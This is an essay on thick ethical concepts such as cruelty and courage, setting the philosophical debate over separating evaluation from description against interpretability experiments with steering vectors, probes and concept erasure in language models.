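Cruelty is a harder test. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no description such as "causes deep suffering" could capture it. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain without normally being cruel, and someone who corrupts a talented youth to keep the youth from fulfilling their promise may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer the first example by adding a motive to the definition: the cruel person wants the pain for its own sake or is indifferent to it. They answer the second by replacing "pain" in the definition with "evil", an evaluative term that covers the waste of a great talent.

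The revised analysis fits both of Putnam's cases but seems too broad. A burglar who doesn't care that his victim will lose her savings causes an evil with indifference, yet "callous" or "greedy" would describe him better than "cruel". Elstein and Hurka offer their analyses as sketches and could limit the kinds of evil that count, perhaps by reusing the first pattern. But they would need a limit that does not amount to "the kinds of evil that it is cruel to inflict".

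A critic might accept this form of analysis and still deny that the thin concept comes first. Perhaps people can tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters for courage only by relying on judgements about courage, and likewise for integrity and other virtues. Elstein and Hurka reply that, if so, someone could know that a goal was worth dying for without knowing whether it was worth sticking to in the face of distractions, which is hard to believe. If the Spartans showed courage by fighting for Greece, they would surely have shown integrity by refusing a bribe to abandon it. The simplest explanation is that "good" means the same thing in both cases.

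In his expansion view, published in 2020, Brent Kyle instead suggests that thick concepts are expansions of thin ones. He compares them to "Chuck is ready", which the context may expand to "ready to party" or "ready for work". Similarly, "admirable" expands "worthy" into "worthy of admiration", "kind" is roughly "good to someone as an end", and "courageous" is roughly "true to a good cause despite risk". Each thick concept therefore contains a thin one, but removing the thin one need not leave a description with the same extension as the thick concept.

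Kyle's formula for courage counts some reckless acts as courageous. A soldier who charges a machine gun when he could have won the same ground safely by waiting an hour is true to a good cause despite risk, but he is reckless. Taken literally, Elstein and Hurka's formula also counts him as courageous, since it compares the good he seeks with the harm he risks, not with what he could have achieved by waiting. Both formulas are only approximate, which is defensible because existing languages may lack the words for an exact analysis. Separabilists have shown how a thick concept could consist of parts and still be one that an outsider couldn't apply correctly, but they haven't given an analysis of any virtue or vice that fits every case.

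### The case for inseparability

McDowell's argument therefore gives no special support to inseparability, and even shapelessness would not establish it. Roberts gives an analysis that accepts shapelessness and still separates the evaluation from the description. On this analysis, a tactful act has to do with other people's feelings and is good because of certain features it has as an act of that kind, but those features follow no descriptive pattern from one tactful act to the next. To reject this analysis, inseparabilists must claim that calling an act tactful evaluates it without calling it good in any respect.

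Tact shows how varied the instances of a thick concept can be. A person may be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to themselves. In Roberts's example, interrupting someone may be impolite but tactful if it stops them from making an embarrassing mistake. Such cases suggest that no fixed list of descriptive features could capture the concept. Separabilists can accept this if they let evaluation determine which features matter.

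Williams argued more directly that thick concepts do not contain thin ones. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use thick concepts confidently but never step back to ask whether their practices are good. He thought that judgements about what is good or bad come from that kind of reflection, so these people would have no concepts of good and bad. If they can understand their own thick concepts, then "bad" is not a component of those concepts. But separabilists can answer that people who condemn treachery, punish it and teach their children to avoid it do have the concept of bad, even if they have no general word for it. Williams's example illustrates what would be possible if thick concepts were inseparable, more than it proves that they are.

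Inseparabilists also have to explain in what sense a thick concept is evaluative. This is easy for separabilists, who can say that "cruel" is evaluative because it contains "bad" and descriptive because it contains a description. Inseparabilists deny that "cruel" has these components, so they need another explanation of what it has in common with an evaluative concept like "bad" and with a descriptive one like "water".

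Dancy answers that thick and thin concepts both have practical relevance built in. When water matters to what someone should do, something further explains why, such as their being thirsty or lost in a desert, but courage needs no further explanation because people expect it to matter. On this view, being competent with a thick concept means knowing both when it applies and what difference it makes in the situation. Rudeness usually counts against an act, for example, but is sometimes exactly right for the occasion. Critics who think that all reasons depend on a person's motivations will reject the contrast between water and courage, because they think both matter only to someone who cares about them or about something they serve. Williams, an inseparabilist, held this view of reasons, so not all inseparabilists can use Dancy's answer.

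In earlier work, Dancy suggested that a thick concept joins a property to an attitude, and that one cannot properly describe either without the other. The property is deserving the attitude, and the attitude is the one that suits the property. Eklund (2011) objects in *What are Thick Concepts?* that the same could be true of "good", which may pick out the property of deserving approval. If so, Dancy's suggestion fails to distinguish thick concepts from thin ones.

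Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare thick concepts to colours. Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can define it as "coloured" plus some further feature, because the only feature that would do is redness. Brutality might similarly be a way of being bad that nobody can define as "bad" plus some further feature. This explains how a concept can be specific and evaluative without having parts. The comparison is imperfect, since one act can be both selfish and brutal, whereas nothing can be red and yellow all over. Also, everything red is coloured, but many philosophers think rudeness is not always bad.

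Roberts later proposed that a concept is evaluative if it ascribes an evaluative property. On this account, a property is evaluative if it is linked to human concerns, can arise from many different underlying features, and never follows from those features alone. Biological fitness seems to meet all three conditions without being evaluative in the relevant sense. People care whether organisms survive and reproduce, many different traits help an organism do so, and whether a trait helps depends on the environment.

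In *Thick Evaluation* (2017), Simon Kirchin takes a broader view of evaluation. He argues that a concept can be evaluative even when the person using it is not for or against anything. This removes the need to find a hidden "good" or "bad" in every use of a thick term, but it also makes the category of evaluative concepts much wider. "Contorted" and even "similar" might count as evaluative, and it is unclear where the category would end.

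None of these accounts is as clear as the separabilist's. That is a disadvantage, but it does not show that inseparability is false, just as the separabilists' trouble with cruelty does not show that cruelty has no analysis. A simple concept has to get its character from something other than its components. Thin concepts raise the same problem, because if "good" has no parts, separabilists also have to explain what makes it evaluative.

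### Evaluation in use rather than in meaning

Most of the philosophers discussed so far assume that the evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning. Simon Blackburn and Pekka Väyrynen deny this. They think the way conversation works, rather than the word's meaning, explains why people use "cruel" to condemn.

Blackburn points out that "frugal" is usually praise, but is a criticism of someone whose main job is offering hospitality. Hare gives the example of a person for whom the cruelty of an act is "just what made it such fun". These uses would be puzzling if "frugal" meant "good in a certain way" and "cruel" meant "bad in a certain way".

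These examples aren't decisive, however. A speaker can convey something other than what a word means, as in sarcasm, so the criticism of the host might come from the speaker and not from the word. Dancy suggests that a thick term's meaning may always include an evaluation, but one that is positive in some contexts and negative in others. Hare's example has another possible explanation, since a person may enjoy cruelty partly because they know it is bad.

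Objectionable thick terms, which embody values one has reason to reject, are a more serious problem for the view that evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning. Many people think "chaste" and "lewd" are such terms. They first became important as an objection to Philippa Foot's 1958 argument that a description can entail an evaluation. Foot argued that an act is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and that to call it rude is to condemn it.

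Eklund applies the same reasoning to "lewd". Suppose, as a simplification, that any overt display of sexuality is lewd, and that anything lewd is bad in some way. It would follow from the meanings of the words that any overt display of sexuality is bad in some way. But a person can deny that without misunderstanding the words. So either the description is not enough to make something lewd, or "lewd" does not entail "bad".

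Väyrynen, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of the debate, defends the second option in a 2013 book. He begins by observing that someone who sees nothing admirable in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", and just as reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?". Negating a sentence normally removes its main content, so "Isolde isn't tall" does not suggest that she is tall. But "Isolde isn't chaste" still suggests that chastity is a good thing. The evaluation is more like something the speaker takes for granted, just as someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes for granted that they joined.

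Blackburn has sometimes suggested that thick terms convey evaluations by conversational implicature, which is what a listener infers from a speaker's choice to say something. If someone replies to an invitation with "I have to work", the listener infers that they aren't coming. But the speaker can cancel the inference by adding "though I'll come anyway". Cancelling the evaluation in a thick term sounds much worse, as in "Taking the last slice of cake was selfish but not bad in any way". Ordinary implicature therefore cannot be the full explanation.

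Speakers can set the evaluation aside less directly. In an example from Eklund, someone says that they enjoyed a carnival but were disappointed that it wasn't lewd, and that they hope it will be lewd next year. The speaker seems to use "lewd" literally and plainly doesn't condemn lewdness. Väyrynen's explanation is that using the word standardly implies the evaluation, but the evaluation is normally "not at issue", meaning that it isn't the main point. Listeners know that people who use "lewd" mostly disapprove of what they apply it to, so they assume disapproval unless something in the conversation suggests otherwise.

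In *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, Kyle defends the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. If "chaste" means "good for showing sexual restraint", then a person who thinks such restraint is never good must conclude that nobody is chaste. They will avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste, because the question suggests that she might be. They will also avoid saying that she isn't, because this suggests that she is unchaste, just as "she isn't happy" often suggests that she is unhappy. Kyle can therefore explain the reluctance, although he needs two explanations and Väyrynen needs only one. The carnival example is harder for him to explain, because he has to say either that the speaker isn't using "lewd" literally or that the remark is subtly wrong. Many people hear nothing wrong with it, but intuitions about such sentences vary.

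If Väyrynen is right, evaluation and description separate easily, because only the description belongs to the word's meaning. Even so, "cruel" could lack a synonym or simpler description, and an outsider might find it very hard to learn. How painful an experience is, for example, depends on both its intensity and its duration, and people weigh these differently in different contexts. Whether an act is courageous may depend in a similar way on how much the agent risked and what they stood to gain.

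### Experiments with speakers

Much of this evidence consists of philosophers' own judgements about which sentences sound contradictory. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter set out to test such judgements on ordinary speakers with a standard linguistic method, which Willemsen describes in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. The researcher takes a sentence, adds words that explicitly cancel a piece of information it conveys, and asks whether the result sounds contradictory. If it does, the information is probably part of the sentence's meaning; otherwise, the listener was probably only inferring it.

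*Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020) reported that speakers could cancel the evaluation in positive thick terms but not in negative ones. Speakers therefore find it more acceptable to call someone courageous and add that this was not meant as praise than to call someone cruel and add that this was not meant as criticism. Neither side in the philosophical dispute had predicted this difference. If the test measured whether evaluation is part of a word's meaning, "cruel" would contain an evaluation and "courageous" would not, which hardly anyone believes.

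Willemsen and Reuter ran three further studies to explain the difference and concluded that it reflects social norms about evaluative language. A possible reason for such norms is that calling someone cruel is an accusation that others may hold the speaker to, whereas praise does less damage if the speaker withdraws it.

Later work supports an explanation that is not specific to thick terms. *The polarity effect of evaluative language* (2022) found the same difference between positive and negative words in sentences with different structures, and also between the thin terms "good" and "bad". "Good" clearly has an evaluative meaning, so if its evaluation is easier to cancel than that of "bad", ease of cancelling is a poor guide to whether an evaluation is part of a word's meaning.

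The failures to cancel are also hard to interpret. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021), Willemsen and Reuter again tested direct cancellation and took the results to support the view that evaluation is part of meaning. Väyrynen objects that his own account also predicts that direct cancellation will sound bad. The two views differ over indirect cases such as the carnival, so experiments would have to test those cases to decide between the views.

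*Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen) uses large collections of text to show that "truly" and "really" often draw attention to the evaluative side of an adjective. This helps to distinguish "courageous" and "awful" from descriptive words such as "narrow" and from words with pleasant associations such as "sunny". The finding is good evidence that people use thick terms differently from merely pleasant or unpleasant ones. All three accounts of thick concepts allow for this difference, including Väyrynen's, which explains it by patterns of use.

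None of these studies tests McDowell's claim that an outsider could not learn to apply a thick term, though it has more support among philosophers than any other part of his argument. Elstein and Hurka accept it for the thick concepts that matter most in ethics, inseparabilists rely on it, and Väyrynen offers his own explanation of why it might be true. Hare is the main dissenter. The remaining disagreement is about what the outsider lacks. Separabilists such as Elstein and Hurka think she lacks the community's views about what is good and bad, while inseparabilists think she lacks a way of evaluating that those views don't supply. If Väyrynen is right, she may only need more practice with a complicated descriptive word.

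## What would a steering vector have to do to capture cruelty or courage?

To capture cruelty, a steering vector would have to steer a model towards the acts that competent speakers call cruel, not just towards pain, wrongdoing or the word "cruel". The philosophers who disagree about what these acts have in common made no predictions about language models. Any such prediction is an inference from their views, which a philosopher could reject while still holding the view it was drawn from.

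If descriptive equivalence is true, a purely descriptive direction could pick out cruel acts by itself, and an evaluative direction would only add disapproval. A separabilist who rejects descriptive equivalence would expect evaluation to help determine which acts count as cruel, but as one component combined with descriptive ones. An inseparabilist would expect any such combination to misclassify some acts, however many descriptive components it has. If Väyrynen is right that the disapproval comes from how people use the word, a researcher should be able to remove it without changing which acts the vector picks out, although the remaining description could be very complicated.

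### A cruelty vector with two parts

Suppose that a model has one direction for evaluation, on which good things score above zero and bad things below, and another for inflicting suffering. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Let the cruelty vector be

$$c = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

which also has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Steering with strength 5 adds $5c = (-3,\ 4)$, so evaluation falls by 3 and suffering rises by 4.

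Now suppose the researcher wants the description without the evaluation and sets the first entry to zero. The remaining vector, $(0,\ 0.8)$, fits painful surgery as well as torture. We can see this by scoring some cases, where a case's score is its evaluation times the vector's first entry, plus its suffering times the second.

| Case | Evaluation | Suffering | Score with evaluation | Score without |
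|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| A careless, agonising overdose | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Necessary surgery without anaesthetic | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Forgery | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The full vector separates torture from surgery, but it can't separate torture from carelessness, since both are bad and both inflict suffering. A separabilist would add a third direction, perhaps for wanting the victim's pain or not caring about it, but an inseparabilist would expect new counterexamples after every addition.

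The right angle between the suffering and evaluation directions is also a convenient assumption. Most writing about suffering is negative, so the suffering direction may well point partly towards negative evaluation. If the cosine of the angle between them were −0.5, a step of 4 towards suffering would lower evaluation by 2, even after the researcher had removed the evaluative part. Experiments have measured this kind of spillover in real models.

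As a rough prediction from this toy model, any two vices would have a cosine similarity of 0.36 if each had −0.6 on evaluation and its own descriptive component at right angles to everything else. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral categories, such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts, so the moral directions share something. But each category pairs a virtue with a vice, so the shared part may represent that a text is about morality rather than that something in it is good or bad.

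### Where addition fails

Suppose that frugality is good in a monk and bad in a host, and that lavishness is the reverse.

| | Monk | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Frugal | good | bad |
| Lavish | bad | good |

No weighted sum of trait and role gets all four cases right. Let $t$ be 1 for frugal and −1 for lavish, let $r$ be 1 for a monk and −1 for a host, and let the valence be

$$V = at + br + k$$

where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are fixed numbers and $V$ is positive for good. The frugal monk requires $a + b + k > 0$ and the lavish host requires $-a - b + k > 0$. Adding the two gives $k > 0$. The frugal host requires $a - b + k < 0$ and the lavish monk requires $-a + b + k < 0$, which together give $k < 0$. The product $tr$ would give the right valence every time, but a product is not a sum.

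The same difficulty arises with a frugality vector. Adding it raises the evaluation of both the monk and the host if the vector includes some positive evaluation, and changes neither evaluation if it doesn't.

But this is true only at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers can combine the vector with its context, so the same addition can have different effects in different contexts. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) showed this in a simple setting in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Then they altered the model's internal record of a state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits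 of the same kind. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match.

A frugality vector could work in the same way, supplying only the trait while later layers compute praise for the monk and criticism for the host. But ordinary steering vectors may act more crudely. Shih and colleagues also tested vectors for putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in the hidden state when the model did the task unaided, and they had little effect when scaled down to that size. Adding a vector that large might overwhelm the context that should determine whether the model praises or criticizes the trait.

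A model could also have a separate direction for the combination itself, in this case for a trait that suits the role. Experiments discussed in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* suggest that models sometimes have such directions even for the XOR of two unrelated features, which is true when exactly one of the features is. Results vary, and one commenter's probes reached over 90% accuracy on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right without any such direction, so a valence probe with 75% accuracy might misjudge every frugal host.

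### Why a successful probe does not refute shapelessness

According to the shapelessness thesis, cruel acts share no non-evaluative similarity, but they may still share an evaluative one. A probe that recognises cruelty in new texts may be detecting this evaluative similarity, so its success doesn't by itself refute the thesis.

Unlike McDowell's outsider, a language model learned from text by people who share the evaluative outlook and condemn cruelty, excuse it and argue about it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that models may approximate the meanings of many evaluative concepts by imitating such text, which may explain why they can often use evaluative adjectives appropriately. If so, the hidden states for torturing a prisoner and humiliating a shy colleague may resemble each other because people object to both for similar reasons. The probe would then pick up a grouping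 that depends on human evaluation.

A critic could reply that the model is a mechanism that turns tokens into numbers, does arithmetic on them and produces a verdict, so its weights amount to a non-evaluative rule for cruelty. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), a limited defence of a moral theory committed to shapelessness, describes a similar, older argument. Frank Jackson and his co-authors objected that words apply to things because of how those things are, and that shapeless moral words would violate this. Defenders of shapelessness cannot simply appeal to complexity, because, as Väyrynen points out in *Shapelessness in Context*, the thesis does not follow if evaluative terms correspond to non-evaluative patterns that are merely too complex for people to state.

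However, both sides already agreed that some rule exists. If acts can't differ in value without differing in some other way, a long enough list of non-evaluative descriptions will cover every cruel act. McDowell argued that a person may have to understand "cruel" to see why the items on the list belong together, and a model's billions of weights don't make that easier to see. A successful probe would be evidence against shapelessness only if researchers could explain its classifications with non-evaluative features that someone indifferent to cruelty could apply to new cases.

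A failed probe would be just as inconclusive. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), the best model's hidden states accounted for only 26% of the variation in how people rated cases on ten moral categories. The models might encode the rest of the information non-linearly, or they might not have it. Vices were generally easier to predict than virtues, so a courage vector might do worse than a cruelty vector for reasons unrelated to the philosophy of thick concepts.

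### Separable meanings and separable directions

Even if "cruel" means "bad" plus a description, a model need not have a separate direction for each part. Whether a method can find the parts depends on what varies in the texts. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) built a method that learns directions from pairs of texts that differ in several unlabelled ways. One pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in colour, texture and evaluation but not in shape. They proved that the method recovers the individual concepts under certain assumptions, including that no two concepts always change together. If every pretty frame in the data were pink and every ugly one grey, the method could not separate prettiness from pinkness.

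English text describes plenty of justified suffering and painless wrongdoing, so a model trained on it has the examples it needs to distinguish suffering from badness. But a researcher's few hundred passages about cruelty may include neither kind of case. The difference in means will then blend suffering with badness, however the concept is structured.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model might represent cruelty as badness plus suffering because this predicts most text well enough. Its directions for badness and suffering would then separate neatly because its representation of cruelty was crude, and inseparabilists could still be right about the human concept.

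Braun lists three possible causes of failed steering: the model entangles the concept with others, the concept's direction changes from one context to another, or the model does not represent the concept linearly. Any of these could happen even with a concept that philosophers can easily distinguish from others.

### Testing transfer and discrimination

Four tests would reveal more about a cruelty vector than checking whether it can make a model write a bully. The first is whether the vector transfers to unfamiliar forms of cruelty. A researcher could build it from scenes of physical violence, then use it to steer the model as it writes a story set in an office, with "cruel" and similar words banned. Readers would then judge whether anyone in the story is cruel. Cruelty in an office is more likely to involve humiliation than violence, so a vector that captured only physical suffering should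 do badly.

A successful cruelty vector would be compatible with every philosophical position. To decide between them, the researcher could compare it with a purely descriptive vector, built from texts that differ in features such as pain and intent but which readers evaluate alike. If the descriptive vector transferred equally well to new cases, that would favour the view that cruelty has a purely descriptive equivalent. If only the ordinary vector transferred, that would support McDowell's claim that nobody can extend the concept to new cases without understanding the evaluation, though a critic could say the researcher had chosen the wrong descriptive features.

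If neither vector transferred, the researcher would need to test a non-evaluative concept such as pain for comparison, since many non-evaluative concepts may be shapeless too, as Väyrynen argues. If a pain vector built from injuries failed on migraines, a cruelty vector's failure on office cases would be no evidence that the concept's evaluative content caused the failure.

A second test is whether the vector distinguishes cruelty from similar cases. Some cases should match cruelty in valence. A nurse who ignores a patient's screams because she enjoys them is cruel, while one who has fallen asleep on duty is careless, but both do wrong. Other cases should match cruelty in description but be justified, such as a nurse who causes the same screams by setting a broken bone when there is no anaesthetic. The researcher could steer the model as it continues a story that begins with a nurse and a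 screaming patient, and have readers sort the endings into cruel, careless and justified. If a vector for suffering produced the same proportions, the cruelty vector would have added nothing.

Suppose the vector confuses cruelty with carelessness. If adding a direction for indifference to pain fixed this, along with cases the researcher hadn't considered, that would favour separability. If every new batch of cases needed another correction, that would favour inseparability, though less strongly, because the researcher might just have started with poor directions. The justified cases test descriptive equivalence, because if descriptive directions can distinguish them from cruelty, evaluation isn't needed to determine which acts are cruel.

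For courage, the matching cases might be two people who run into a burning house, one to save a child and the other to fetch a phone. The danger is the same, but only the first goal is worth the risk. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the concept of courage includes an evaluation of the goal, so a courage vector would have to respond to the goal's value. A vector that combined danger with general approval could produce a story in which the narrator admires the person who fetches the phone.

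### Testing a change of valence

In the third test, a researcher steers the model towards frugality in stories about the monk and the host, then asks it to assess each character. If it approves of the monk and criticises the host, the vector has supplied the trait and later layers have computed the valence. That result would fit Blackburn and Väyrynen, who place the evaluation outside the word's meaning, and also Dancy, who thinks the meaning can carry different valences in different contexts. If the model praises both, the vector probably carries a fixed positive evaluation, as one would expect if "frugal" meant "good in a certain way".

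The researcher should try several steering strengths, because strong steering might produce praise for the host by overriding the context. Even then, the result would matter more for engineering than for philosophy, because the view that "frugal" always means something good is also compatible with criticism of a frugal host.

Finding out how common such reversals are would be more informative. Roberts argues that inseparabilists are committed to a radical form of holism, on which a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another or make no difference to it. If she is right about this and inseparability is true, fixed vectors should fail for many thick concepts in many contexts. If reversals are confined to a few words such as "frugal", a separabilist can treat them as exceptions.

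### Erasing the evaluation

The fourth test is to remove evaluative information from the hidden states and see how much of the concept remains. Setting the first entry of the toy vector to zero changed only the vector, so later layers could still use the evaluation in the hidden states. Linear concept erasure instead changes the hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen label, such as whether a text evaluates something negatively.

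*LEACE* (2023) gives a method and a proof that it makes the smallest change that achieves this. The proof relies on a simple fact. A linear classifier can do no better than giving every text the same answer, by standard measures of error, exactly when the average hidden state is the same for each value of the label. To make the averages equal, the method replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}PW\,(h - \bar{h})$$

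where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. The matrix $W$ rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part. When the data already have an average of zero and vary equally in all directions, this amounts to deleting each hidden state's component along the steering vector, as *MidSteer* (2026) shows. In the toy model, it would set every case's evaluation to zero.

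Erasure can leave other information largely intact. In *LEACE*, erasing gender from a model's representations of short biographies lowered a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing a label at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can reconstruct it from what remains. *LEACE* therefore also introduces a procedure that erases the label at each layer in turn, starting with the first.

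If a model could still tell torture from necessary surgery after such an erasure, that would favour descriptive equivalence, or Väyrynen's view that evaluation is not part of the meaning. If it confused the two but still recognised suffering, the researcher could add back a single number for how good or bad each act is. Separabilists would expect this to restore the distinction, while inseparabilists would expect general badness to be a poor substitute for what was erased. Courage needs two erasures because, on Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the model should still tell the child case from the phone case after the researcher removes the verdict on the act, and lose the distinction only when the researcher also removes the evaluation of the goal.

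These readings assume that the erasure works as intended, but it may not, for two reasons. The first is that it removes only linear information. In the frugality example, writing trait first and role second, the two good cases are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the two bad cases are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Both pairs average $(0, 0)$, so the method would erase nothing, yet a later layer could still compute the valence by multiplying trait by role.

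The other problem is that cruelty and negative evaluation go together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this limits what erasure can do. Suppose that 40% of the negative texts are about cruelty, but only 5% of the others. Take any linear score for cruelty, and suppose that it averages $\mu_1$ on cruel texts and $\mu_0$ on the rest, whether or not they are negative. The average score of negative texts then exceeds that of other texts by

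$$(0.40 - 0.05)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Erasing evaluation forces this difference to zero, so $\mu_1$ must equal $\mu_0$ and the score no longer detects cruelty. A score can still detect cruelty only if it also varies with evaluation among the cruel texts or among the others, which means some evaluative information remains. Using 85 pairs of facial attributes, He and colleagues found leftover information of this kind in all four image models they tested.

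The proof applies to any two labels that tend to occur together. If erasing evaluation also removes cruelty, their correlation alone could be the reason, and if cruelty survives, the erasure may have been incomplete. He and colleagues suggest erasing the label separately within each class, but for cruelty this requires texts that describe cruel acts without condemning them, such as a story whose narrator enjoys them. A researcher could also test how the same erasure affects a descriptive concept that is just as strongly associated with negative texts, such as tumours. If it damaged cruelty no more than tumours, the damage would not be evidence that evaluation is part of the concept of cruelty.

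## Do language models represent evaluation separately from description?

A researcher can erase evaluation from a model's hidden states only if the model represents evaluation in a form the researcher can find. There is good evidence that language models do, since they use many of the same internal components to evaluate mocking a child, avoiding a host and losing a raffle. It is much less clear whether they represent the descriptive side of a concept such as cruelty separately from this shared evaluation, because few experiments have varied one while keeping the other fixed.

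### Osgood's dimensions in language models

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft and hard or ugly and beautiful. Three underlying dimensions captured most of the information in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later research found the same three dimensions in many countries.

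A recent survey of 1,750 people in the United States repeated the exercise. On the evaluation dimension, "fraud" and "thief" were at one end and "graceful" and "peace" were at the other. "Sword" and "army" were at the strong end of the potency dimension, and "tornado" and "puppies" were at the active end of the activity dimension.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the embedding matrix, the table that a model uses to turn each token into its first vector. They built 28 semantic axes, which are directions running from one opposite to the other. Each axis came from ten pairs of antonyms. For the axis from cruel to kind, let $a_j^{+}$ be the vector for "kind" or a similar word, and $a_j^{-}$ the vector for its opposite. The axis is

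$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}}{\lVert a_j^{+}-a_j^{-}\rVert}$$

They then measured the cosine between each axis and the vectors for 301 other words. In Google's Gemma 3 models, these cosines correlated with the survey's human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. In all three sizes of Gemma, the first dimension, which explained most of the variation in the words' positions, ran from bad to good. The second was closer to what they call "vibrancy", which runs from "plain" to "spicy", than to potency. The third roughly matched activity.

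In a follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied hidden states in the middle of the network, where researchers usually steer. They used 360 words and 32 axes in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Correlations with human ratings ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. They also analysed the axes themselves, separately from the words. The first three dimensions explained more than 45% of the axes' variance in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for any three dimensions if the axes had been at right angles. The first dimension again matched the good–bad dimension of the survey.

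This is strong evidence that models have a general good–bad dimension, but it doesn't show that they separate evaluation from description. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in both, so an axis built from them mixes the two. A better comparison would use words that differ in only one. Thrifty and stingy people both avoid spending money, but only "stingy" is a criticism, so subtracting "stingy" from "thrifty" should leave mostly evaluation. "Generous" and "thrifty" are both praise, so subtracting one from the other should leave mostly description.

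### Spillover and the cost of removing it

Steering a word along one axis also moves it along any axis that overlaps with the first. Pushing the word's vector along one axis by a fraction $\alpha$ of the vector's length moves it along a second axis by $\alpha\cos\theta$ of that length, where $\theta$ is the angle between the axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline used $\alpha = 0.33$. With a cosine of 0.3, this moves the vector about a third of its length along the first axis and about a tenth along the second.

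This geometry doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will change. To test whether they do, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the models which of two antonyms they associated more with a word. They applied the vector only to that word's hidden states, so it could not simply make the answer word more likely. In their illustration, pushing "piano" towards beautiful makes the model more likely to call a piano soft. Across all pairs of axes, the cosine between the two axes predicted the direction and size of the spillover.

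Kozlowski and colleagues had already found the same pattern with embeddings, where moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also moved it towards "kind". In the smallest Gemma model, steering along one axis changed answers on the axes most closely aligned with it by about 10 percentage points. This spillover was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but so was the effect on the intended axis. Steering seems to have less effect on the large model in general, so its axes may be no more independent than the small model's.

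One way to reduce spillover is whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors for all tokens vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde u = \Sigma^{-1/2}u$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries of the token vectors vary together. Whitening separates axes that shared variance. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They concluded that the overlap between axes is part of what the words mean to people, and that removing it distorts the model's representation.

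This is weak evidence for inseparability, even though forcing kindness apart from other good qualities made the model's representation of kindness match human ratings less closely. People rated words such as "winter" for kindness, and winter can't be kind in the way a nurse can. The ratings therefore record associations, some of which are not part of the concept. People tend to rate soft things as kind, for example, although a nurse can be kind while being very firm. Whitening might remove such associations and lower the score without making the model any worse at recognising kind acts. It also preserved four fifths of the agreement with the ratings. The result is a reason for caution about orthogonal directions as an engineering goal, but it reveals little about the structure of kindness.

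### Moral verdicts and other verdicts

Different kinds of evaluation could share a good–bad geometry and still depend on separate mechanisms. A model might use one set of components to classify theft as bad and another to classify rudeness as bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this directly in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*.

A language model might complete the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". Components that affect the choice might respond to moral content, to the judgement of conduct by any standard, or only to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

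| What the pair is about | Number of pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | trimming / hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
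| Things and situations | 40 | a harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

They tested these phrases on 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, following each phrase once with "is morally" and once with "is". A model's verdict was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

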